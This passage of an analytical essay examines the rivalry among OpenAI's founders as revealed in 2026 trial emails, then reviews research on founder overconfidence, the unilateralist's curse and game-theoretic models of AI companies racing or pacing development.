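He wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares and initially control the board. In a text exchange in September, Brockman and Zilis discussed how he was "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50% to 60%. OpenAI (2024) describes his position as a demand for "absolute control" and, in its summary, quotes his statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". His sentence continues "but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, with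 a quarter of the influence for himself, and wrote that if all the others were against his side, "we should probably lose". The full email makes him seem rather less intent on keeping absolute control, although he was still asking the others to trust that he would give it up.

Brockman and Sutskever didn't trust him to. On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes. They wrote that Musk's plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he had shown during the talks how much control mattered to him. They reminded him of his own fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

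They were nearly as hard on Altman. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" had driven their own decisions, which was why they had not objected to Musk's control sooner. They also said they had avoided thinking seriously about what success would mean because it seemed "so hubristic", which suggests that not all founders start out convinced of their own destiny.

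Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". The next morning, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Altman testified that he and the others started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The emails give this limited support. They show that in 2015 he wanted five people in control, which is still very few.

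### Brockman's diary

Brockman told the jury that he had faced "a fork in the road": the founders could hand OpenAI to Musk or raise capital for a for-profit company without him. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote in his diary, according to Sherwood News, and he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Then he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also thought Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). He wrote about his worry over Musk's power and his hope for a fortune close together, and did not rank them.

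News organizations disagree about when Brockman wrote this. Sherwood News gives August 2018, but Musk had already left the board by then, so Brockman no longer had anything to get out from. Fortune, drawing on the judge's order, gives September 2017, and Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses co-founder on billions in OpenAI trial* (2026) also places the entry in 2017. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which makes it look like deceit. But if he wrote it before 20 September, he was comparing two versions of a for-profit company, which Musk wanted as well. The earlier date seems a little more likely, because Brockman was still weighing Musk's terms, which Musk withdrew on 20 September.

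A second entry is harder to excuse. At a meeting on 6 November 2017, Altman and Brockman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Afterwards, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". (A B corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) The judge cited this note when she refused to dismiss Musk's fraud allegations before the trial. One of Musk's lawyers told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

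But three months later they were not running a B corp. On 31 January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit", and its leaders did not set up the for-profit arm until March 2019. Brockman may have been unsure in November what would happen. If so, he and Altman should not have reassured a donor, but giving that reassurance while unsure is a lesser fault than having a secret plan.

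Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Molo asked why Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit if his goal had been $1 billion. Brockman said he had asked Altman how to donate his money.

### Billions a year, 2018

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded a message from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, who thought that OpenAI could never pay for research on Google's scale by itself and that its best hope was to attach itself to Tesla. Musk agreed, though he thought the chance of matching Google would be small even with Tesla's support. OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. According to OpenAI's account of his departure, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and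 that he would build one himself.

Brockman had tried to persuade him to stay with the nonprofit. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that its staff were not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He also claimed that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety", at least in broad strokes, within three years. This is the plainest statement in the correspondence of the belief that critics ascribe to founders. Brockman was writing to a major donor who was about to leave, so he may have been overselling. He was wrong about the three years, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows.

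In his last warning, in December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change, the probability that OpenAI would be relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. He added that Jeff Bezos's rocket company was hopelessly behind SpaceX and that only ego kept Bezos from seeing it.

These emails hurt Musk's later case because in them he told the people running a nonprofit that they needed more money than any donor was offering. They also offer an explanation of the race that does not depend on anyone's vanity. If competing with Google cost billions a year, anyone who insisted on competing would eventually need investors.

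In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the for-profit arm, and Musk's only comment was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. In October 2022, disturbed by a report that valued OpenAI at $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". He complained that he had provided almost all of the "seed" and "A" rounds, using a start-up investor's terms for what had been donations.

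### Distrust as a reason to start a company

Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Musk and kept him from controlling OpenAI, so he pursued his ambitions at Tesla and later at xAI. Each of them believed that AGI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and each worried mainly about someone else having that control. Musk advised the others to go and start a company, which is how people with this much money and reputation usually respond to a disagreement.

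Musk gave similar reasons for founding xAI. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough. He said he now wanted to build a third option besides Google and OpenAI, an AI devoted to seeking the truth. In March he had set up xAI and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

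Anthropic fits this pattern less well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders among its founders. Amodei has said that a careful company can make the whole industry safer. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft had driven him out. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that the leaders of an AI company must be honest and sincere, and that anyone working for leaders who lack these qualities is contributing to something bad. These remarks express distrust, but not the fear of one man's dictatorship that Brockman and Sutskever described. Amodei also gave this account years after he left, and no court has made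 Anthropic's founders hand over the messages in which they planned their departure.

Distrust doesn't always lead people to start a new company. Jan Leike went to work for Anthropic after complaining about safety at OpenAI. People who join an existing company aren't founders, so a history of founders will overstate how often distrust leads to a new competitor.

It can also make a race harder to end. Altman wrote in the announcement he sent to Musk in 2019 that OpenAI was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a competitive race, even at the cost of its investors' profits. To do that, OpenAI's leaders would have to find a rival whose leaders they trusted, and the correspondence suggests they would struggle to.

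### Fear, control and money

Fear of what others would do with AGI best explains the founding of OpenAI. Altman and Musk set it up as a nonprofit when there was little money in the field for either of them. Two months after the launch, in a private email about salaries, Musk was still complaining of "extreme mental stress" over DeepMind.

The 2017 negotiation is better evidence that Musk, at least, wanted control. OpenAI reports that he later declined several offers of shares in its for-profit arm, which would be strange if he mainly wanted money. It also says he mentioned on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but that is one side's memory. Altman's motives are harder to read. His colleagues didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and he wrote in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI, so money was probably not the whole explanation.

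Someone who fears a rival's control and someone who wants control for himself will often do the same thing: build a company and refuse to hand it over. The difference shows when they have to give up their own power. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they would surrender their shares and personal control, and make themselves "easily firable", if it meant working with him. Musk made a similar concession when he offered to let his influence shrink to a quarter, but he had been annoyed two weeks earlier when the others asked for an ironclad agreement.

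The best evidence that the founders wanted wealth is Brockman's diary and his joint admission with Sutskever about financial return. Both date from the period when the founders were dividing up shares in a company that did not yet exist. Sutskever had earlier passed up millions at Google to join a nonprofit, as Brockman pointed out to Zilis. An ownership stake seems to have encouraged people to think more about money than they had before, which is a reason to worry about how AI companies are organized as well as about who leads them.

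Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on a few powerful people and their rivalries. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, expected AI development to continue even if OpenAI did not. The emails give some support to both views. The founders fought bitterly over who should be in charge, and the outcome probably added at least one competitor to the field. But they hardly disagreed that they needed more money and computing power and had to challenge Google quickly.

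## Research on founders' overconfidence, and what happens when many decide alone

The trial records show how a handful of founders thought in private. To find out whether founders in general are overconfident, researchers have surveyed thousands of them, run simulated markets and compared founders with hired managers. They distinguish overestimation, which is thinking that one's own performance is better than it is, from overplacement, which is wrongly thinking that it is better than other people's. Critics who say that founders believe they are specially fit to build AI are accusing them of overplacement.

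### New owners' estimates of their chances

For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had become business owners, typically about a year earlier. They asked each owner for the odds, out of 10, that the business would succeed, and then for the odds of "any business like yours". The average answer was 8.1 for the owner's own business and 5.9 for similar ones. A third gave their own business 10 out of 10. About 68% thought their odds were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse.

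Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years. The owners' error is hard to measure exactly, because a business that changes hands hasn't necessarily failed, and the survey didn't define success. But these problems don't explain why so many owners rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, since both questions asked about succeeding.

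Poorly prepared owners were also about as optimistic as well-prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital, and found that together they explained about 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their chances of success. If the same is true of AI founders, outsiders can learn very little about their competence from their confidence.

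The owners had already committed themselves, and people tend to talk up choices they have made, so some of the optimism may be a result of starting a business rather than a cause. But *Overconfidence in Entrepreneurship Students*, a summary of a 2024 study by Van Ewijk, describes high overconfidence among students at the start of an entrepreneurship course. By the end, women's confidence had moved closer to their abilities, while men's had stayed too high.

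Optimism may also help owners. Half of those in the 1985 survey worked 60 hours a week or more, and they might have given up sooner if they had judged their chances objectively. Cooper and colleagues advised owners to find outsiders, such as board members, who could judge the business with more detachment, rather than trying to make the owners less optimistic.

### Entering a crowded market

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, used a game to test whether overconfidence makes people start businesses, which a survey cannot show. In each round, players had $10 and decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50. Any entrants below them lost their $10, and players who stayed out kept theirs. If nine players entered a market with room for four, the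 top four shared $50 and the other five lost $50 in total, so the entrants as a group made nothing.

In half the rounds chance decided the ranking, and in the other half it depended on how well players did at puzzles or a quiz on sports and current events. Nobody learned their rank until the end. Players entered more often when skill decided the ranking, and the entrants' average combined profit fell from $16.87 a round to a loss of $1.56. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and these forecasts suggested that most of the excess entry came from overconfidence rather than from underestimating the number of competitors.

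For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people in advance that their pay would depend on skill. This attracted people who thought they were good at the quiz, and these volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others would think the same of themselves. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. Entrants in these sessions lost an average of $13.13 a round when skill decided the ranking.

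Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with equal numbers of men and women. They tested 118 people in New Zealand and then 112 in the Czech Republic, where the task was adding numbers.

| Entrants' average combined profit per round | Ranked by chance | Ranked by skill |
|---|---|---|
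| Camerer and Lovallo, all sessions | $16.87 | −$1.56 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, players told in advance about skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | $29.27 | $26.15 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | 235 crowns | 207 crowns |

Profits were again slightly lower when skill decided, but in both countries the gap could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.19). Telling people about the skill test in advance did not widen the gap. Danková and Servátka conclude that the original result does not hold for a mixed population. In New Zealand, women who had signed up knowing about the sports quiz entered in 27% of their decisions, against 43% for women who had not been told. They were probably right to be cautious, because they scored worse on the quiz than the men.

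Neither replication found that men responded more strongly than women when skill decided the ranking, so the fact that most AI founders are men is not a good reason to favor the original experiment. The claim that overconfidence causes excess entry is therefore less well supported than readers might expect from its fame.

There is also evidence that people neglect how good their competitors are. Schüßler (2018), in *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, let people choose whether to compete at a paid task. Some would face opponents drawn from all participants, and others would face only people who had also chosen to compete. Detailed feedback helped people judge their own performance more accurately, but they still ignored which kind of opponent they would face.

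This doesn't fit OpenAI's founders very well, since they worried constantly about DeepMind. How hard the task looks matters too. According to *Overconfidence*, an online chapter, Moore and colleagues found in 2007 that too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard. Building AGI looks hard to most people, so on this evidence it should attract too few companies, unless founders think the hardest part is already over.

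### Founders in charge of large companies

Owners of small shops and student volunteers differ greatly from the head of OpenAI. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, studied a somewhat closer group, the chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies. They found that founders who ran these companies used more optimistic language than hired chief executives, both on Twitter and in earnings calls. Founders were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that were too high. The forecasts are better evidence than the optimistic language, which may just be good salesmanship, because anyone can check a forecast against the result.

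Founders may also act on this confidence. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, based on a large survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risks than hired managers. It attributed the difference to overconfidence.

None of these studies measured the founders of AI companies, but researchers could do so by collecting the founders' dated predictions and scoring them. The emails from the OpenAI trial contain two predictions that might be used. Brockman was too optimistic about solving safety, and Musk was much too pessimistic about OpenAI's chances against Google. A proper study would need many more predictions, including some from founders whose companies failed.

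The failures matter because survivors of a risky market are a selected group. If bold bets usually fail but occasionally pay off enormously, the most successful founders will include many overconfident people, even if overconfidence ruined most of the founders who had it. A founder who has already beaten long odds may also have good reason to be confident. Anyone who looks only at the winners can't tell whether confidence, unusual ability or luck helped them succeed.

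### The case that overconfidence aids innovation

The best defense of founder culture is that many founders are overconfident and society benefits from it. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, studied American companies between 1993 and 2003. They judged chief executives' confidence partly by how journalists described them and partly by whether they held on to valuable stock options. An executive whose job and reputation already depend on one company would usually be wise to cash in such options, so one who keeps them probably expects the share price to keep rising.

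Companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation, obtained more patents and received more citations to those patents. The advantage remained after Hirshleifer and colleagues controlled for research and development spending, so these companies also got more innovation from each dollar. Their share returns were more volatile, but Hirshleifer and colleagues did not find that overconfidence was associated with lower sales, a lower return on assets or a lower market value relative to assets. The extra innovation appeared only in innovative industries, which helps the case for AI founders.

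Galasso and Simcoe (2011) suggest a plausible reason for this in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*. In their model, chief executives innovate to prove their ability, and those who underestimate the chance of failure are more willing to try. They therefore start some projects that a better-calibrated executive would wrongly reject. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that large American companies still run by their founders invested more in research and development than those run by successors, though he did not measure confidence.

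The case for overconfidence is stronger still from society's point of view. When an ordinary invention fails, the inventor and a few investors lose money, but when it succeeds, most of the benefit goes to competitors who copy it and customers who enjoy it for decades. Companies left to themselves will therefore probably innovate too little, and some overconfidence may move them closer to the right amount.

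Innovative companies may simply choose bold chief executives, in which case the boldness didn't cause the patents. But even if it did, the research measures gains and losses to companies, so it would miss a disaster that fell on everyone else. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can tolerate volatile returns because the successes offset the failures, but nothing would offset a catastrophe that affected the whole world. So the innovation research gives a good reason to tolerate overconfident founders when their failures mostly hurt themselves, but a much weaker one when the failures would mostly hurt other people, as critics fear with AI.

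### The unilateralist's curse

A group can take too many risks even if nobody in it is overconfident. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a case where any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm, and the estimates contain random errors. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the group. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few would do little harm, went ahead, and rabbits overran large areas of farmland.

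Suppose that five AI companies have each built a model that is too dangerous to release. Each company tests its model independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that any one company correctly holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. For N companies that each have a probability p of making the mistake, it is

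1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten companies, the chance that at least one errs rises to 65%. If overconfidence doubled each company's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the combined chance would be 67% with only five companies. In this model, every extra competitor adds to the danger, however well-meaning its founder. The 10% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

The result depends heavily on who decides. Suppose each company also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, and all five now have to decide about the same model.

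| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five pool their test results | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| Any one company can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Pooling works well because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the errors follow a bell curve, averaging five equally good estimates divides the typical error by the square root of five, or about 2.2. A 10% chance of a wrong verdict then falls to about 0.2%. A majority vote is nearly as good and requires companies to share only their conclusions.

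A veto reverses the problem, because the company most pessimistic about a proposal then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A pause that needs every company's consent has the same weakness. If the pause would be worthwhile but each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it isn't, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses and the pause fails. The arithmetic is therefore a stronger argument for collective decisions than for caution in itself.

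All these figures hold only if the companies make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. They hire each other's researchers and use similar tests, so if one company misses a danger, the others may well miss it too. In the extreme case where all five always make the same mistake, the chance of a release falls from 41% to 10%, but voting and pooling can no longer reduce it.

Companies that can't share their results could still protect themselves by asking, before they release a model, why nobody else has released one like it, since the others may have seen something they missed. In one version of their mathematical model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a participant should act only if its estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least 0.54 times the typical error when two participants can act, and by at least the full typical error when four can. But a company that follows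 this advice while its rivals don't will often lose the lead, a problem that mathematical models of racing address.

### Who should have a say

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. AI founders generally assume the opposite, as Altman did when he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Such a founder might accept the arithmetic and still go ahead, because he thinks his model would be safer than the one a rival would release next month. He may be right, but his rivals probably think the same of theirs, and they can't all be right. Overplacement therefore matters here, although the paper's mathematical model does not depend on it.

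A vote among the leading companies would also leave out some relevant people. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A researcher who thought AGI too dangerous to build would not have founded a company to build it, so a vote of frontier companies would lean toward going ahead even if every company voted honestly. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, but they don't settle the question.

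They generally advise people in this situation to be less willing to act alone, but admit that history does not clearly support this advice. Much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes this admission.

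Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. They also suggest that acting alone may have done good in the past because scholars deferred far too much to authority, and the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. That defense of mavericks is weakest where deference is already rare. In founder culture, people who go ahead when others object win admiration and funding, so the AI industry probably has no shortage of mavericks.

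## Mathematical models of racing and slowing down

The unilateralist's curse can cause trouble even among companies that gain nothing by being first. Economists and philosophers have built other models, called race models, to study what happens when companies do gain by being first. They imagine an industry with a few simple rules and work out what its companies would do if each pursued its own interest, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no company could gain by changing only its own. The conclusions follow from the rules with certainty, but they apply to OpenAI or Anthropic only to the extent that the rules do.

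### How much safety a leader can afford

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four parts:

- *Capability* (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- *Safety* (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete ones. Each team chooses its own level.
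- *The winning rule* is that the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- *Enmity* (e) is how much a team minds losing, again from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Musk's early emails about DeepMind come fairly close to that view.

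Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the runner-up values at s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore leave the leader alone only if

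s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e

So the highest safety level the leader can sustain is Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, that level is only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the level rises to 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls to 80%. The runner-up could then win by dropping its own safety level to 0.1, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because the leader's success is already worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the runner-up. The leader can take every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as e.

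More teams usually mean more danger, partly because they leave less room between the best two. With two teams, the average lead is a third of µ, and with five it is a sixth. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
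| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner of a larger field is rarely weak. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

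Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own can make the race safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on enmity (e) and on how much capability matters (µ). With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, for example, the chance of disaster is 33% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they also know each other's.

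"Racing to the Precipice" recommends reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. OpenAI's 2019 offer to merge with a "value-aligned organization" is a step of this kind. But the teams in the paper's model choose a safety level once and never see how the others respond, which matters a good deal for its result about information.

### More rivals, and racing at a loss

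Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), using a different argument. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

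They also find a critical number of companies above which everyone races even though achieving AGI has become a losing proposition. Companies do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explained in a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches. A company that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

As a made-up example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Every company loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the builder gains 100 if it succeeds. A company with no rivals would expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so it wouldn't build AGI. Now suppose a rival is going to build it regardless. A company that drops out expects −60. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −40, which is better than dropping out. If two companies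 each expect the other to build AGI, both will race, although each would prefer that neither did.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan addresses the same puzzle for countries. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when they face extreme uncertainty. Yet the United States and China are speeding up, even as they acknowledge that AGI could be catastrophic.

If this is right, founders who warn about AI may still build it because they expect others to go ahead, and they needn't be vain or insincere. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this also explains why companies ask for rules that bind their rivals too. It could explain the requests that Amodei and Altman made on 30 November just as well as conscience could.

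More resources per company always bring AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. Extra money reduces the risk below the critical number, because companies can fund both speed and safety, but increases it above that number. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda favors limiting the number of companies and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of ordinary competition policy. Applying this advice would require knowing whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, and that depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

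### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when outside rules would improve on what developers do by themselves. In their basic model, two developers race for a prize. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. The result depends heavily on whether the race is in what they call the early regime, where the prize is near and much larger than any profits along the way.

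If both developers in such a race are careful, they finish together and share the prize. If both are careless, they also share it, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Per unit of time, being careless together earns them s(1 − p) times as much as being careful together. They are therefore better off careful if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

With s at 1.5, that means a risk above 33%.

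But developers copy whatever succeeds, and a careful developer always loses to a careless one. Call half the prize, earned at the careful pace, one unit. A careful developer earns one unit against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer earns 2s(1 − p) against a careful rival, because it takes the whole prize sooner, and s(1 − p) against a careless one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, carefulness spreads only when 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p), or

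p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, developers end up careful without regulation only if the risk exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they end up careless even though all of them would earn more by being careful, so regulation helps. Below 33%, a safety rule only delays the benefits. Adding competitors raises the upper limit, which widens the range where regulation is needed.

When the prize is distant, profits along the way matter more, and careful developers usually win without intervention. Han and colleagues find that regulators might even need to encourage risk-taking in this case, where the danger is small. A company that wrongly thinks superintelligence is two years away may still behave as it would if the prize really were that close.

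Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. In some versions of the model, the setback also hurts the other racers, and the main results for the early regime stay the same, but nobody outside the race loses anything. The 33% therefore shouldn't be read as an acceptable chance of catastrophe. People who could lose their lives rather than a prize would presumably want rules at a far lower level of risk.

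### Two companies that can react to each other

In September 2026, two economists took up Amodei's call to pace the frontier. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

Each company's capability rises at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies face a hazard λ, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits grow at rate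 α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β.

Suppose the companies start level, exactly at the threshold. If they both keep pace with it, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. With a discount rate of r, their future profits are worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

times this year's profit. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future just as a higher discount rate would. Taking the hazard as constant above the threshold, racing is worth

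1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth from racing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, both companies prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

This comparison shows only what the companies would choose if they could choose together. Whether each would stick to pacing or racing depends on how the other would respond. To see the difference, suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20 and r is 0.15. These annual rates are illustrative, not estimates.

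| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Both |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

Below 5%, pacing fails because a company that starts level with its rival and races at full speed can't fall behind. It is guaranteed at least the full value of racing whatever its rival does, so it won't accept any outcome worth less than that.

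The upper limit is (1 − g)α, which is 15% here. It is higher than 5% because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from the other's progress, a benefit that a company slowing down alone doesn't get. Above 15%, the danger is so great that a company does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

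Between 5% and 15%, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both may therefore race, even though both would be better off pacing. An announcement that changed their expectations might be enough to move them from racing to pacing, without anyone forcing them.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold keeps to the threshold's speed while its rival races to catch up, so the leader must be willing to give up its lead. Postponing a slowdown could make it impossible, because a leader already far above the threshold may refuse to wait. Waiting would sacrifice too much growth, and the leader's existing AI would remain dangerous meanwhile.

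Pacing is easier when safety progress is faster, companies are more patient, or the hazard is higher. A measure that only makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous could therefore encourage companies to race. Raising the threshold faster doesn't have this drawback.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a rival sees a company's new AI system only when the company deploys it, after a delay of L years. If the company secretly races during the delay, it gains a lead of L(1 − g), or three months of full-speed work when L and g are both 0.5. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't close the gap.

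In the example above, with a hazard of 6% a year, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is about one year or less. At 10%, the delay can be almost six years, because restarting the race would be worse for the cheater too. At 15% or more, the delay doesn't matter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

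This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that companies are safer when they know less about each other. But in their model each team chooses only once, so it can use information about its rivals only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Companies that keep making decisions can also use the information to detect cheating and respond to it. Frontier companies release new AI models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis probably fits them better.

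### The prize and the shared hazard

Rivalry and the externality described at the start both push companies to go too fast, and critics often don't distinguish them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure each separately. Gan models three companies from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

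A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. Delay gives safety research more time but also means living with dangerous AI for longer. Gan defines V, the value of a month, as the net reduction in hazard from another month's delay. Each of N companies contributes an equal part of the hazard, so if only one takes an extra month, the industry's hazard falls by V/N.

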